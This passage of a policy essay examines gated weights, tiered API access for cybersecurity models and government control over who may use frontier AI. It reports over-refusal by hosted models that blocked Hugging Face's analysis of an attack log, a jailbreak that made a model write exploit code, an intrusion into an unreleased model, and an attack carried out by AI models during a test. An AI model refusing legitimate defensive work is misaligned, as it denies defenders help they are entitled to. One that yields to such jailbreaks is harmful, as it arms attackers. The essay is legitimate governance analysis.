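Özcan and colleagues propose a more generous form of gating for models that are too risky to publish but valuable to science. Developers would let credentialed researchers download the weights through a verified-access programme. Özcan and colleagues recommend learning from two biomedical collections: dbGaP, a US government archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which holds health data from 500,000 British volunteers. Both check researchers before granting access and set conditions on how they use the data.

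UK Biobank has since had a serious breach. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned it that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. The oversight committee of UK Biobank (2026) reported in June that staff had examined more than 160 listings. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer data about individual participants, without names or addresses.

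The committee traced the three listings to projects that UK Biobank had approved. In one case a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another a temporary employee had done the same. Three years earlier, Solaiman had named credential sharing as a weakness of gated access. The committee had to rely largely on accounts from the hospitals involved, which it couldn't independently verify.

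Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. According to The Next Web, researchers had also accidentally posted participants' data on the code-sharing site GitHub, and UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 to get it removed.

UK Biobank had already restricted downloads when Özcan and colleagues recommended it as a model for downloads in 2025. From 2012, approved researchers could download data to their own computers, on condition that they deleted it when their project ended. In 2024, UK Biobank began requiring nearly all researchers to work on its own online platform. It tried to stop people from taking participants' data off the platform, but it didn't check the files of results they were allowed to export, and the data got out in those files. It has since closed the platform and said it would not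 reopen it until a person, or eventually a program, checks every file that leaves.

Data that researchers downloaded under the old rules is harder to deal with. The committee recommends asking them to confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects, and auditing some of them. It aims to remove the old copies "as far as possible", acknowledging that some may remain.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the breach that checking people before they get access is not enough, and that oversight has to continue while they use the data. UK Biobank seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the biobank would reopen in phases, check both researchers and their institutions more strictly, and monitor more actively for violations.

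Leaked weights are harder to contain than leaked health data. A marketplace can take down a listing for health records before anyone buys them, but once weights are on a torrent there is no single seller to stop. Weights should be easier to keep on a platform in the first place, though. A table of health records can pass for a file of results, but several terabytes of weights would stand out among the charts and summaries that researchers normally take away.

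Özcan and colleagues also suggest such a platform, a "sandbox" where researchers can experiment on a model without getting the raw weights. With good export checks, they could inspect the model and even retrain it. But they couldn't work in private or keep a permanent copy, and the developer could again monitor their work and intervene. A sandbox is a form of hosted access. The institution that was supposed to show how verified downloads could work has largely replaced downloads with hosted access.

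Gated weights are still a third option between "open-weight" and "fully closed" when the group of recipients is small. A dozen well-guarded laboratories could have almost all the benefits of publication for years. With thousands of recipients, the weights would probably leak eventually, and the developer wouldn't be able to choose when that happened.

### Where laws draw the line

Some legal duties also depend on whether a model is open. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of some open general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and details of the architecture, and release the model under a free and open-source licence. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

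The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that frontier models have passed. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they intend to publish the weights. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act makes some allowance for open models. Özcan and colleagues explain that it emphasises documentation, warnings to users and safeguards before publication, because a model is hard to monitor once published.

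Because of the licence requirement, the EU's line does not separate releases that can be reversed from those that cannot. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 exclude licences that limit use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial agreement. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but large resellers need Moonshot's agreement to offer it, so it would probably not qualify even if it were small enough. Yet its weights are as impossible to recall as those of a model with a permissive licence.

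The United States reportedly takes the opposite approach to frontier models. In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework under which the government can examine certain models before release, but it has not published the text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It reportedly leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.

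Accounts differ on how far the exemption reaches. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says it covers American open-weight models, though these might face review later if their capabilities leap ahead. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) observes that the exemption appears not to cover the models that worry Washington most, which are the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

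The review takes place before release, when every model is still closed-weight, so a model can count as open only because its developer says it will publish the weights. It is unclear how officials would classify a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reached customers before its weights appeared.

China's proposed export controls on AI distinguish public from non-public technology, and using a model from possessing it. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries on 16 October, proposed controls on 23 AI technologies but left out technology that is already public, for instance because a developer has open-sourced it or described it in a paper. According to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would cover transferring the technology abroad or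 installing it on foreign servers, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API.

A new open release falls between these categories, because the technology is not yet public when the developer decides to publish it. The ministry says in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the developer files. The draft would still ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws with AI.

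### Does the law find a boundary or make one?

Some of these rules reflect a difference between open and closed models that would exist without them. If anyone can already download a model, requiring an export licence for it would stop almost nobody from getting it. The Chinese exemption for public technology and the American assurance about released models both reflect this.

Irreversibility doesn't justify leniency before publication, though. If anything, it justifies more scrutiny, because the developer's last good opportunity to deal with a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model is before publishing it. The US framework, as reported, leaves out the models for which early testing matters most. Özcan and colleagues had warned Europe a year earlier against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and similarly capable open ones face very little.

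An AI Frontiers essay defends treating open models more gently. Many rules assume that a developer has custody of its model and can control who uses it, which an open developer cannot do. Exemptions for small or cheap models create what the essay calls a "regulatory cliff", because an open developer that crosses the threshold suddenly faces duties or liability with no clear way to comply.

This objection holds for only some duties. It would be unreasonable to make an open developer monitor every user or withdraw a faulty version. But an open developer can test a model before publication as well as a closed one can, because testing doesn't require control of it afterwards. AI Frontiers itself accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations and document their decision to release. A law could therefore apply the same tests to all models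 of similar capability and distinguish between open and closed only in the duties that follow release.

Where the law does distinguish between open and closed models earlier, it gives developers new reasons to choose one or the other. A US company could avoid the review by promising to publish its weights. Nolan reports that some in the industry fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", which would push developers the other way. Neither reason concerns whether publishing a particular model would be safe.

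Such categories are worst for gated weights. In the EU, a developer that sends its weights only to approved researchers gets no open-source exemption, because the weights aren't public. Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could use a model through an API without an export licence, and a developer could publish its weights with an automatic licence. Sending the same weights to ten selected laboratories abroad would apparently count as an ordinary technology export, with no exemption or automatic licence unless another exception applied. A Chinese developer that chose this more cautious option would then face more paperwork than one that published its weights.

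## Tiered access through an API

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can offer tiered access, giving groups of users different capabilities or safeguards depending on who they are and what they need. For example, it can let a bank's security team do things with the model that it forbids to users it doesn't know. Anthropic and OpenAI both built large programmes of this kind in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same skills.

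### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, named the underlying idea "structured access." In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed out that AI software is both information that people can share and a tool that they can use without owning it. A developer could therefore keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and still let people use the safe ones. To do so, it would have to restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought this would work best through the cloud, because software is much harder to protect when it runs on the user's own machine.

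An API with the same rules for everybody already counts as structured access. Providers have a reason to vary the rules by user, because they often can't tell from the text of a request whether it is dangerous. An analyst who wants to understand a piece of malicious code and a criminal who wants to improve it may paste in the same file. A filter that checks only the file has to allow both requests or block both, so the provider needs to know something about the sender to treat them differently.

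Suppose, for illustration, that one in fifty of the people who submit such files is an attacker, and that vetting approves 90% of defenders and 5% of attackers. Out of every 5,000 applicants, it would approve 4,410 defenders and 5 attackers, so only about one approved user in 880 would be an attacker. The provider could therefore be far more permissive with approved users. But vetting would also reject a tenth of the defenders, and the few attackers who passed would have a less guarded model than before.

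### From application to expulsion

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out each step of such a scheme in its current form, which dates from October 2026.

To prove their identity, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both also describe their security work before applying for one of three tiers.

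| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious code, confirming reported flaws | Attacking systems with their owners' permission, writing code that exploits flaws | The same for systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
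| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

Higher tiers require stronger evidence from applicants. A firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the top tier.

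Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards stay in place, and every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Even approved users should expect the filters to block some permitted work by mistake.

Anthropic monitors approved users for misuse, and they must normally let it retain their data for this purpose. They must also protect their accounts, because anyone who steals a trusted customer's login gets that customer's version of the model. Defense Access currently requires organisations to replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days, and Red Team Access requires background checks on staff.

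Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users through the API automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

A developer that releases weights only to approved applicants can vet them as carefully as one that offers access through an API, but it can adjust users' filters, monitor their use and revoke their access only if it hosts the model.

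### Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's first programme for its strongest cybersecurity model was closer to a guest list. On 7 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had decided not to release the model generally because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Partners were to use it to repair their own systems first. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

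Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It also announced about 150 more members, in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, more than 200 companies and governments had access, and others had spent two months lobbying for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

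The same June announcement estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members would be one in a thousand of them. Picking members by hand could protect the most important software but not reach most of the people who needed protection.

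Anthropic sells the same model in two versions. The latest pair came out on 9 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for users whom Anthropic has vetted for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

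When Fable's safeguards flag a request, the user usually gets an answer from an older, weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, while API customers must set up the fallback themselves. Fable and Mythos therefore differ much more in some fields than in others. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. For rediscovering known software flaws, it reports only Mythos's score, 89.6%, because Fable's safeguards intervene in such tasks.

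These safeguards are difficult to make precise. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities. A week later Axios reported on the launch of the first Fable. A filter that erred on the side of blocking made the release possible, and an Anthropic manager told Axios that it might also block some legitimate security work. Such a filter is easier to accept if the people it wrongly blocks can apply for an exemption, so the public version and the vetted version depend on each other.

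Some customers benefit from Mythos without being able to prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background on a fixed task, such as scanning a company's code, and return only a list of flaws or suggested repairs. The reasoning is that misuse is most likely when someone can steer the model directly. This seems right, but restricting access this way doesn't remove the risk. An attacker who has obtained somebody else's code could use the list of flaws, or work out the flaws from the repairs, so the provider still has to know whose code it is scanning.

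### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, varies the model as well as the safeguards by tier. Its two tiers, introduced in August 2026, are Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. According to OpenAI's overview, Blue reduces refusals on several of its general models. Red does so on more of them, including the strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, and adds models specialised for cybersecurity. The newest of those, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

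Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red. They must be adults with a paid account, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee admission, nor does a contract with OpenAI. Reduced refusals stay off until an approved customer switches them on, which limits the damage if someone uses the wrong account for ordinary work.

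The two companies give independent researchers different access. A researcher who passes Anthropic's checks can use Mythos 5.2, its strongest model, for defensive work. The same researcher in Daybreak Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with standard safeguards and has to choose an older model to get fewer refusals. Neither policy is obviously wrong. They reflect different guesses about how much assurance a passport and a security key provide, and a researcher whom one company restricts may get more access from the other.

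Daybreak probably has more people than Anthropic's programme, but the figures are old and rough. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, TestingCatalog reported that access was expanding from a small pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's programme page gives no total for its new tiers.

OpenAI also reaches customers through intermediaries. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which can use the models on behalf of their clients. The clients receive the results without getting access to the models. A hospital with no security researchers may prefer this because it would not know how to use a specialised model itself.

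### The intruders of April

Members of a private online group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. They apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier addresses. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group also used information that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. Bloomberg reported on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, that the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

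The incident counts against any claim that hosting limits a model to approved users. A provider can cut off intruders only after noticing them, and here they seem to have had access for two weeks. They appear to have been hobbyists curious about unreleased models. A criminal group would have had less reason to show its access to a journalist.

It was still a much smaller failure than a leak of the weights would have been. The group could use Mythos Preview but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route. Suppose 5,000 organisations can use a hosted model, each has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder in, and the provider shuts out each intruder after two weeks. There would be about 50 intrusions a year, and about two intruders would have access on an average day. If the provider shut them out within a day, there would be none on most days. If the same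 number of recipients held gated weights, at the same 1% risk, the weights would almost certainly leak within the year, and nobody could recall the leaked copies.

Cutting off an intruder does not undo everything. Someone who used the two weeks to find an unknown flaw in a web browser would still know about it.

### What supporters of open weights would get

Tiered access gives people who oppose publishing weights most of what they ask for. It is harder to say what it gives people who want open weights, because they want at least six things and different kinds of API supply different ones. An ordinary API only answers requests. A fine-tuning API also lets customers retrain the model on the provider's computers. A deep research tier would resemble the sandbox that Özcan and colleagues suggest, where approved researchers can study and alter a model without receiving its weights.

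| What people want | Ordinary API | Fine-tuning API | Deep research tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and offline use | No | No | No |
| Modification | Through instructions only | Yes, within the provider's limits | Yes, within the provider's limits |
| Study of the internals | No | Hardly | Yes, as far as the provider allows |
| Permanence | No | No | Only if the provider keeps old versions |
| Low price | Yes, for light use | Usually, for light use | Depends on who pays for the computing |
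| Independence from a supplier | No | No | No |

The cybersecurity tiers of Anthropic and OpenAI belong in the first column. Their models refuse fewer requests, which matters a great deal to people who would otherwise download an open model and remove its safeguards to do legitimate work. Members must complete a longer application, but their access is otherwise the same as that of ordinary API customers.

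Verified users may have less privacy than ordinary customers. Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of Fable and Mythos users for 30 days by default, and members of its verification programme need an exemption to avoid retention. It is developing a system that would let customers store this data in cloud space they control while automated checks run on it. That would help a bank that worries about its records, but its requests would still go to a model on somebody else's computers. An API also needs a network connection, so a laboratory that has to stay offline cannot use any of the tiers.

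Tiered API access also does little to provide permanence. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, after which no one will be able to repeat an experiment on it there. The terms of access change as well. OpenAI told individuals already in its programme to get a physical security key by 1 October 2026 or lose their access, and Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on 15 December. These are sensible precautions, but someone who has downloaded a model doesn't have to meet new access requirements to keep using it. A US government decision also made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable in 2026.

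An API does best on price. The weights of the largest open models require roughly forty H100 chips, which cost about $1 million. At Fable's price, $1 million buys 25 billion output tokens, ignoring the charge for input. A small team generating a million tokens a day would take 68 years to use them up. A company running thousands of agents might generate a billion a day and use them up in under a month, so buying chips can be cheaper for heavy users. Many people also use open models cheaply without buying chips, because hosting companies compete to offer the same weights.

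Independence is the benefit that tiered access is least able to provide, because access lasts only as long as the supplier grants it. A security start-up that joined Anthropic's programme would need separate approval to use its access in services for customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI forbids members to pass on their access outside its partner programme. With an open-weight model, the start-up would have to check the licence, but it wouldn't have to describe its product to a company that may be planning a similar one.

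Every tier of API access requires proof of identity, while downloading a model usually doesn't. Vetting therefore excludes some honest people who look for software flaws, either because they prefer to stay anonymous or because they live in places where proving that they work in security would be unwise.

### How far a research tier could go

Researchers call access to a model black-box if they can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box if they can examine the whole calculation. White-box access includes the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes, and the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the result. Grey-box access lies in between.

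Academics complained about black-box APIs well before the current programmes began. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what outside researchers would need from Shevlane's idea. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites them and Casper and colleagues (2024) as finding that existing APIs lacked the depth and flexibility for many important kinds of research and evaluation, but leaves open how to give outsiders enough access without exposing developers to theft or misuse.

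An API can technically give much deeper access to a model than commercial APIs do. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a hosted service that lets researchers run experiments on a model's internals remotely. Researchers submit their experiments in a standard format, and many users share one running copy of the model, so each laboratory does not have to pay for its own machines. The service also shows that companies limit access through their commercial APIs by choice, not because hosting requires it.

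The service was built for open-weight models, however, so it has no secret weights to protect. A deep research tier for a closed-weight model would put that model's weights at some risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that white-box access allows the most accurate tests for dangerous abilities but creates the greatest security risk. The risk grows as the tier reveals more, because someone who can read enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or possibly even its weights.

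This is a reason to limit the tier rather than abandon it. The same paper recommends leaving the weights on the developer's servers or having evaluators work on the developer's premises, with legal and physical safeguards. A few dozen auditors could work this way, but it would suit a doctoral student on another continent less well, and supporters of open weights often have such people in mind.

The paper also notes that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for testing models that users will later be able to modify. A developer considering publishing its weights could therefore first use a research tier to let outsiders try to remove the safeguards. If they succeed easily, the developer can still decide not to publish.

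### The Hugging Face breach

Attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and hosted models then refused to help the company analyse the attack. This is a hard case for tiered access, because the company was plainly a defender and needed help at once.

The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 actions, too many for people to read quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to reconstruct what had happened using frontier models behind commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis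 that would normally take days.

Hugging Face's business is built on sharing open models, so it had an interest in telling the story this way. But OpenAI (2026), whose models had carried out the attack during a test, confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies got in touch. Hugging Face also drew a modest conclusion, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

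A better tier could have prevented most of the refusals. Anthropic's Defense Access now expressly covers responding to break-ins and analysing malicious code, and it includes Mythos. In July the programme had a single level, which covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable. Even then, an approved team might have finished analysing the log with Opus, though nobody can be sure how much the filters would still have blocked.

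The harder problem was getting access in time. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. That is quick for an identity check, but a company with an intruder in its network may need help sooner. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme only after the attack. A provider could run an emergency line for victims, but attackers would call it too, and staff would have to tell them from victims under pressure. Companies would do better to get approved before an incident. Hugging Face similarly advises having an open model vetted and ready beforehand. With either kind of model, the companies that most need help will often be those that didn't prepare.

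Any tier of API access would have required Hugging Face to send the log outside its own systems. The log contained stolen credentials, and the company counted keeping them in-house as a second benefit of using GLM-5.2. Hugging Face also did not know at the time whose model had attacked it. If it had been a member of OpenAI's programme, it might have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company responsible. OpenAI might then have recognised the attack sooner, but a victim may reasonably want to study the evidence before sharing it with anyone.

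A high tier could have made things worse. The intruder collected credentials as it moved through Hugging Face's systems, and if any of these had given access to an account with reduced safeguards, it could have used the defenders' model. Providers ask for hardware keys and short-lived passwords to prevent this, and those precautions would probably have helped. But an intruder gains less by stealing access to an open model on a company's own machines, because anyone can download the model anyway.

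The breach also counts against the view that closed weights keep dangerous capabilities under control. The models involved were OpenAI's, running inside the company with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect the public service. Hugging Face had wondered whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an open one. Vetting customers does nothing about internal use like this, because the developer's own staff always have more access than any customer tier.

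Hugging Face thus needed two things that July, a model that would read the log and a way to keep the log to itself. A well-run tier can provide the first to anyone who enrols in time. The second required running a model on its own machines, which Hugging Face could do only because Z.ai had published model weights.

### Closed-weight, but not fully closed

By the logical test, vetted tiers are like any other API. They are a third option between open-weight and fully closed release, but they are still closed-weight because the developer keeps the weights. Even a research tier would be closed-weight for this reason, no matter how much else it revealed about the model.

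The test doesn't depend on how many people have access. Mythos Preview stopped being fully closed when its first outside partner began using it, so by April, when roughly fifty organisations were using it, it was already a third option in the logical sense. For a hospital that wasn't one of them, however, it was effectively fully closed.

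## Who decides who gets access

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and a hospital that wasn't chosen had no say in the decision. Some critics object to this more than to the filters or the price. They think a model with tiered access is still a closed model, because everyone who uses it depends on a gatekeeper's goodwill. Solaiman made a version of this objection in 2023, writing that an organisation that gates a model still makes the critical decisions and so adds to the concentration of power.

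### A permission that somebody can take back

The objection can be put as an argument:

1. People can use a hosted model only while a gatekeeper permits it.
2. The gatekeeper can withdraw the permission at will.
3. Anyone who can take away at will something you depend on has power over you, even if they never do it.
4. Tiers change how many people have permission and what it covers, but not who can withdraw it.
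5. Therefore tiered access leaves power where it was when the model was fully closed.

Premise 3 is a general claim about power, and it seems right. A tenant whose landlord can evict her on any day has a reason not to complain about damp, however pleasant the landlord is. A security company that could lose its best tool overnight has a similar reason not to criticise its supplier. The other premises are about how access to AI works in practice, and events in the summer of 2026 tested them.

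### June and July 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with officials. Under one clause, none of this may be read as requiring a licence.

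Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5's release.

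The government cited national security. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

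Anthropic obeyed but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models by this standard would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a statute and through a transparent, fair process.

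Anthropic's tests supported the complaint. Less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reports that the signatories considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They saw the task the jailbreak unlocked as secure code review, which defenders do every day.

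In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn such small demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Yet the government let Mythos back first, approving access for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June while Fable stayed off. That order looks backwards if only the models' capabilities matter. It makes more sense if officials trusted a list of known recipients more than the filters on a public product.

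On the same day, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported roughly 20 approved customers. OpenAI's own *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim, that the company limited the preview at the government's request and shared the participants' names with officials. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

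The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after almost three weeks offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models. Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 was cleared for a broad launch about a week later, after an evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

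In mid-July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. One of them expected future rollouts to need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

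Anthropic has since gone back to offering Fable to everyone and Mythos to users it has vetted. The government helps vet users only for the top tier, a smaller role than CNBC's source expected. But the rules for vetting the models themselves are still unclear. The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

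### How the argument stands up

This episode supports Premise 1. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access in one evening through no fault of their own. Anyone running Kimi K2.7 on their own machine was unaffected.

The events also support the claim that a power can influence companies even when it isn't used. OpenAI complied with a request rather than an order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI said a short delay offered the best path to a broad release, which is compatible with the think tank's explanation. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about the government's ability to switch off its models.

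Premise 2 is true of the present arrangements, though it needn't be true of every tier. The users who lost access to Fable had no hearing, and even Anthropic had to reconstruct the reasons. The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, which is routine for executive orders. A company can still sue under other laws, but an applicant turned away from a list of trusted partners can't rely on the order itself.

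The objection goes wrong at premise 4. Under full closure, only the developer benefits from the model. Under tiered access, a Glasswing partner that used Mythos to repair its software keeps the repairs even if it loses the model the next day. Tiers spread the benefits of use, which are worth having, but they don't spread control. The conclusion should therefore be only that tiered access doesn't give users control.

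Control over access also moved in June from Anthropic to the Commerce Department. A developer that keeps its weights on its own computers can cut off access, and whoever can command the developer can do so too. Critics of concentrated power usually focus on the companies, but the same arrangement gave a government more control over a model than it could have had if the weights had been published.

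Better identity checks could make this worse, because they let a provider treat users differently as easily for bad reasons as for good ones. The directive affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. If Anthropic had had such controls, the government could have shut out every foreign user without affecting American customers, and Americans would probably have protested less.

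A gatekeeper's power matters less when customers have alternatives. A customer refused by Anthropic can try OpenAI, which limits how far either company can abuse its position. But a government can restrict all the providers in its territory at once. On 26 June, both companies' newest models were available only to small groups that officials had approved or at least knew about. Everyone else had to use an older model or one whose weights somebody had already published.

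### Company, government or independent body

If someone has to decide who gets access, the obvious candidates are the developer, the government and an independent body. None of them does well on all three of accountability, expertise and conflict of interest.

A developer answers to its shareholders, its customers and the law of contract. An applicant it turns away is not yet a customer and has little power over it. A government answers to voters, courts and legislators, but in June they had a say only after the decision, if at all. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, summed up her complaint as "No law. No process. No oversight." People on the right had a similar complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. An independent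 body would answer to whoever appoints and pays it, so its accountability would depend on the statute that set it up.

The developer has the most expertise on the model itself, having built it and being able to test it more deeply than anyone, but it knows less about the model's effects on the outside world. Solaiman observed that one organisation rarely has all the disciplines needed to foresee those effects. A government has intelligence about attackers that no company can match, and it may have had reasons in June that it couldn't share. But the public could examine only one report, which most specialists found unremarkable. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questions whether the right offices are in charge, because the Treasury leads the order's new clearinghouse for software flaws while agencies with more cyber expertise only advise. The NSA decides which models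 the order covers, which is easier to defend on technical grounds. A new independent body would start without the models or the intelligence and would have to hire from the people it oversees.

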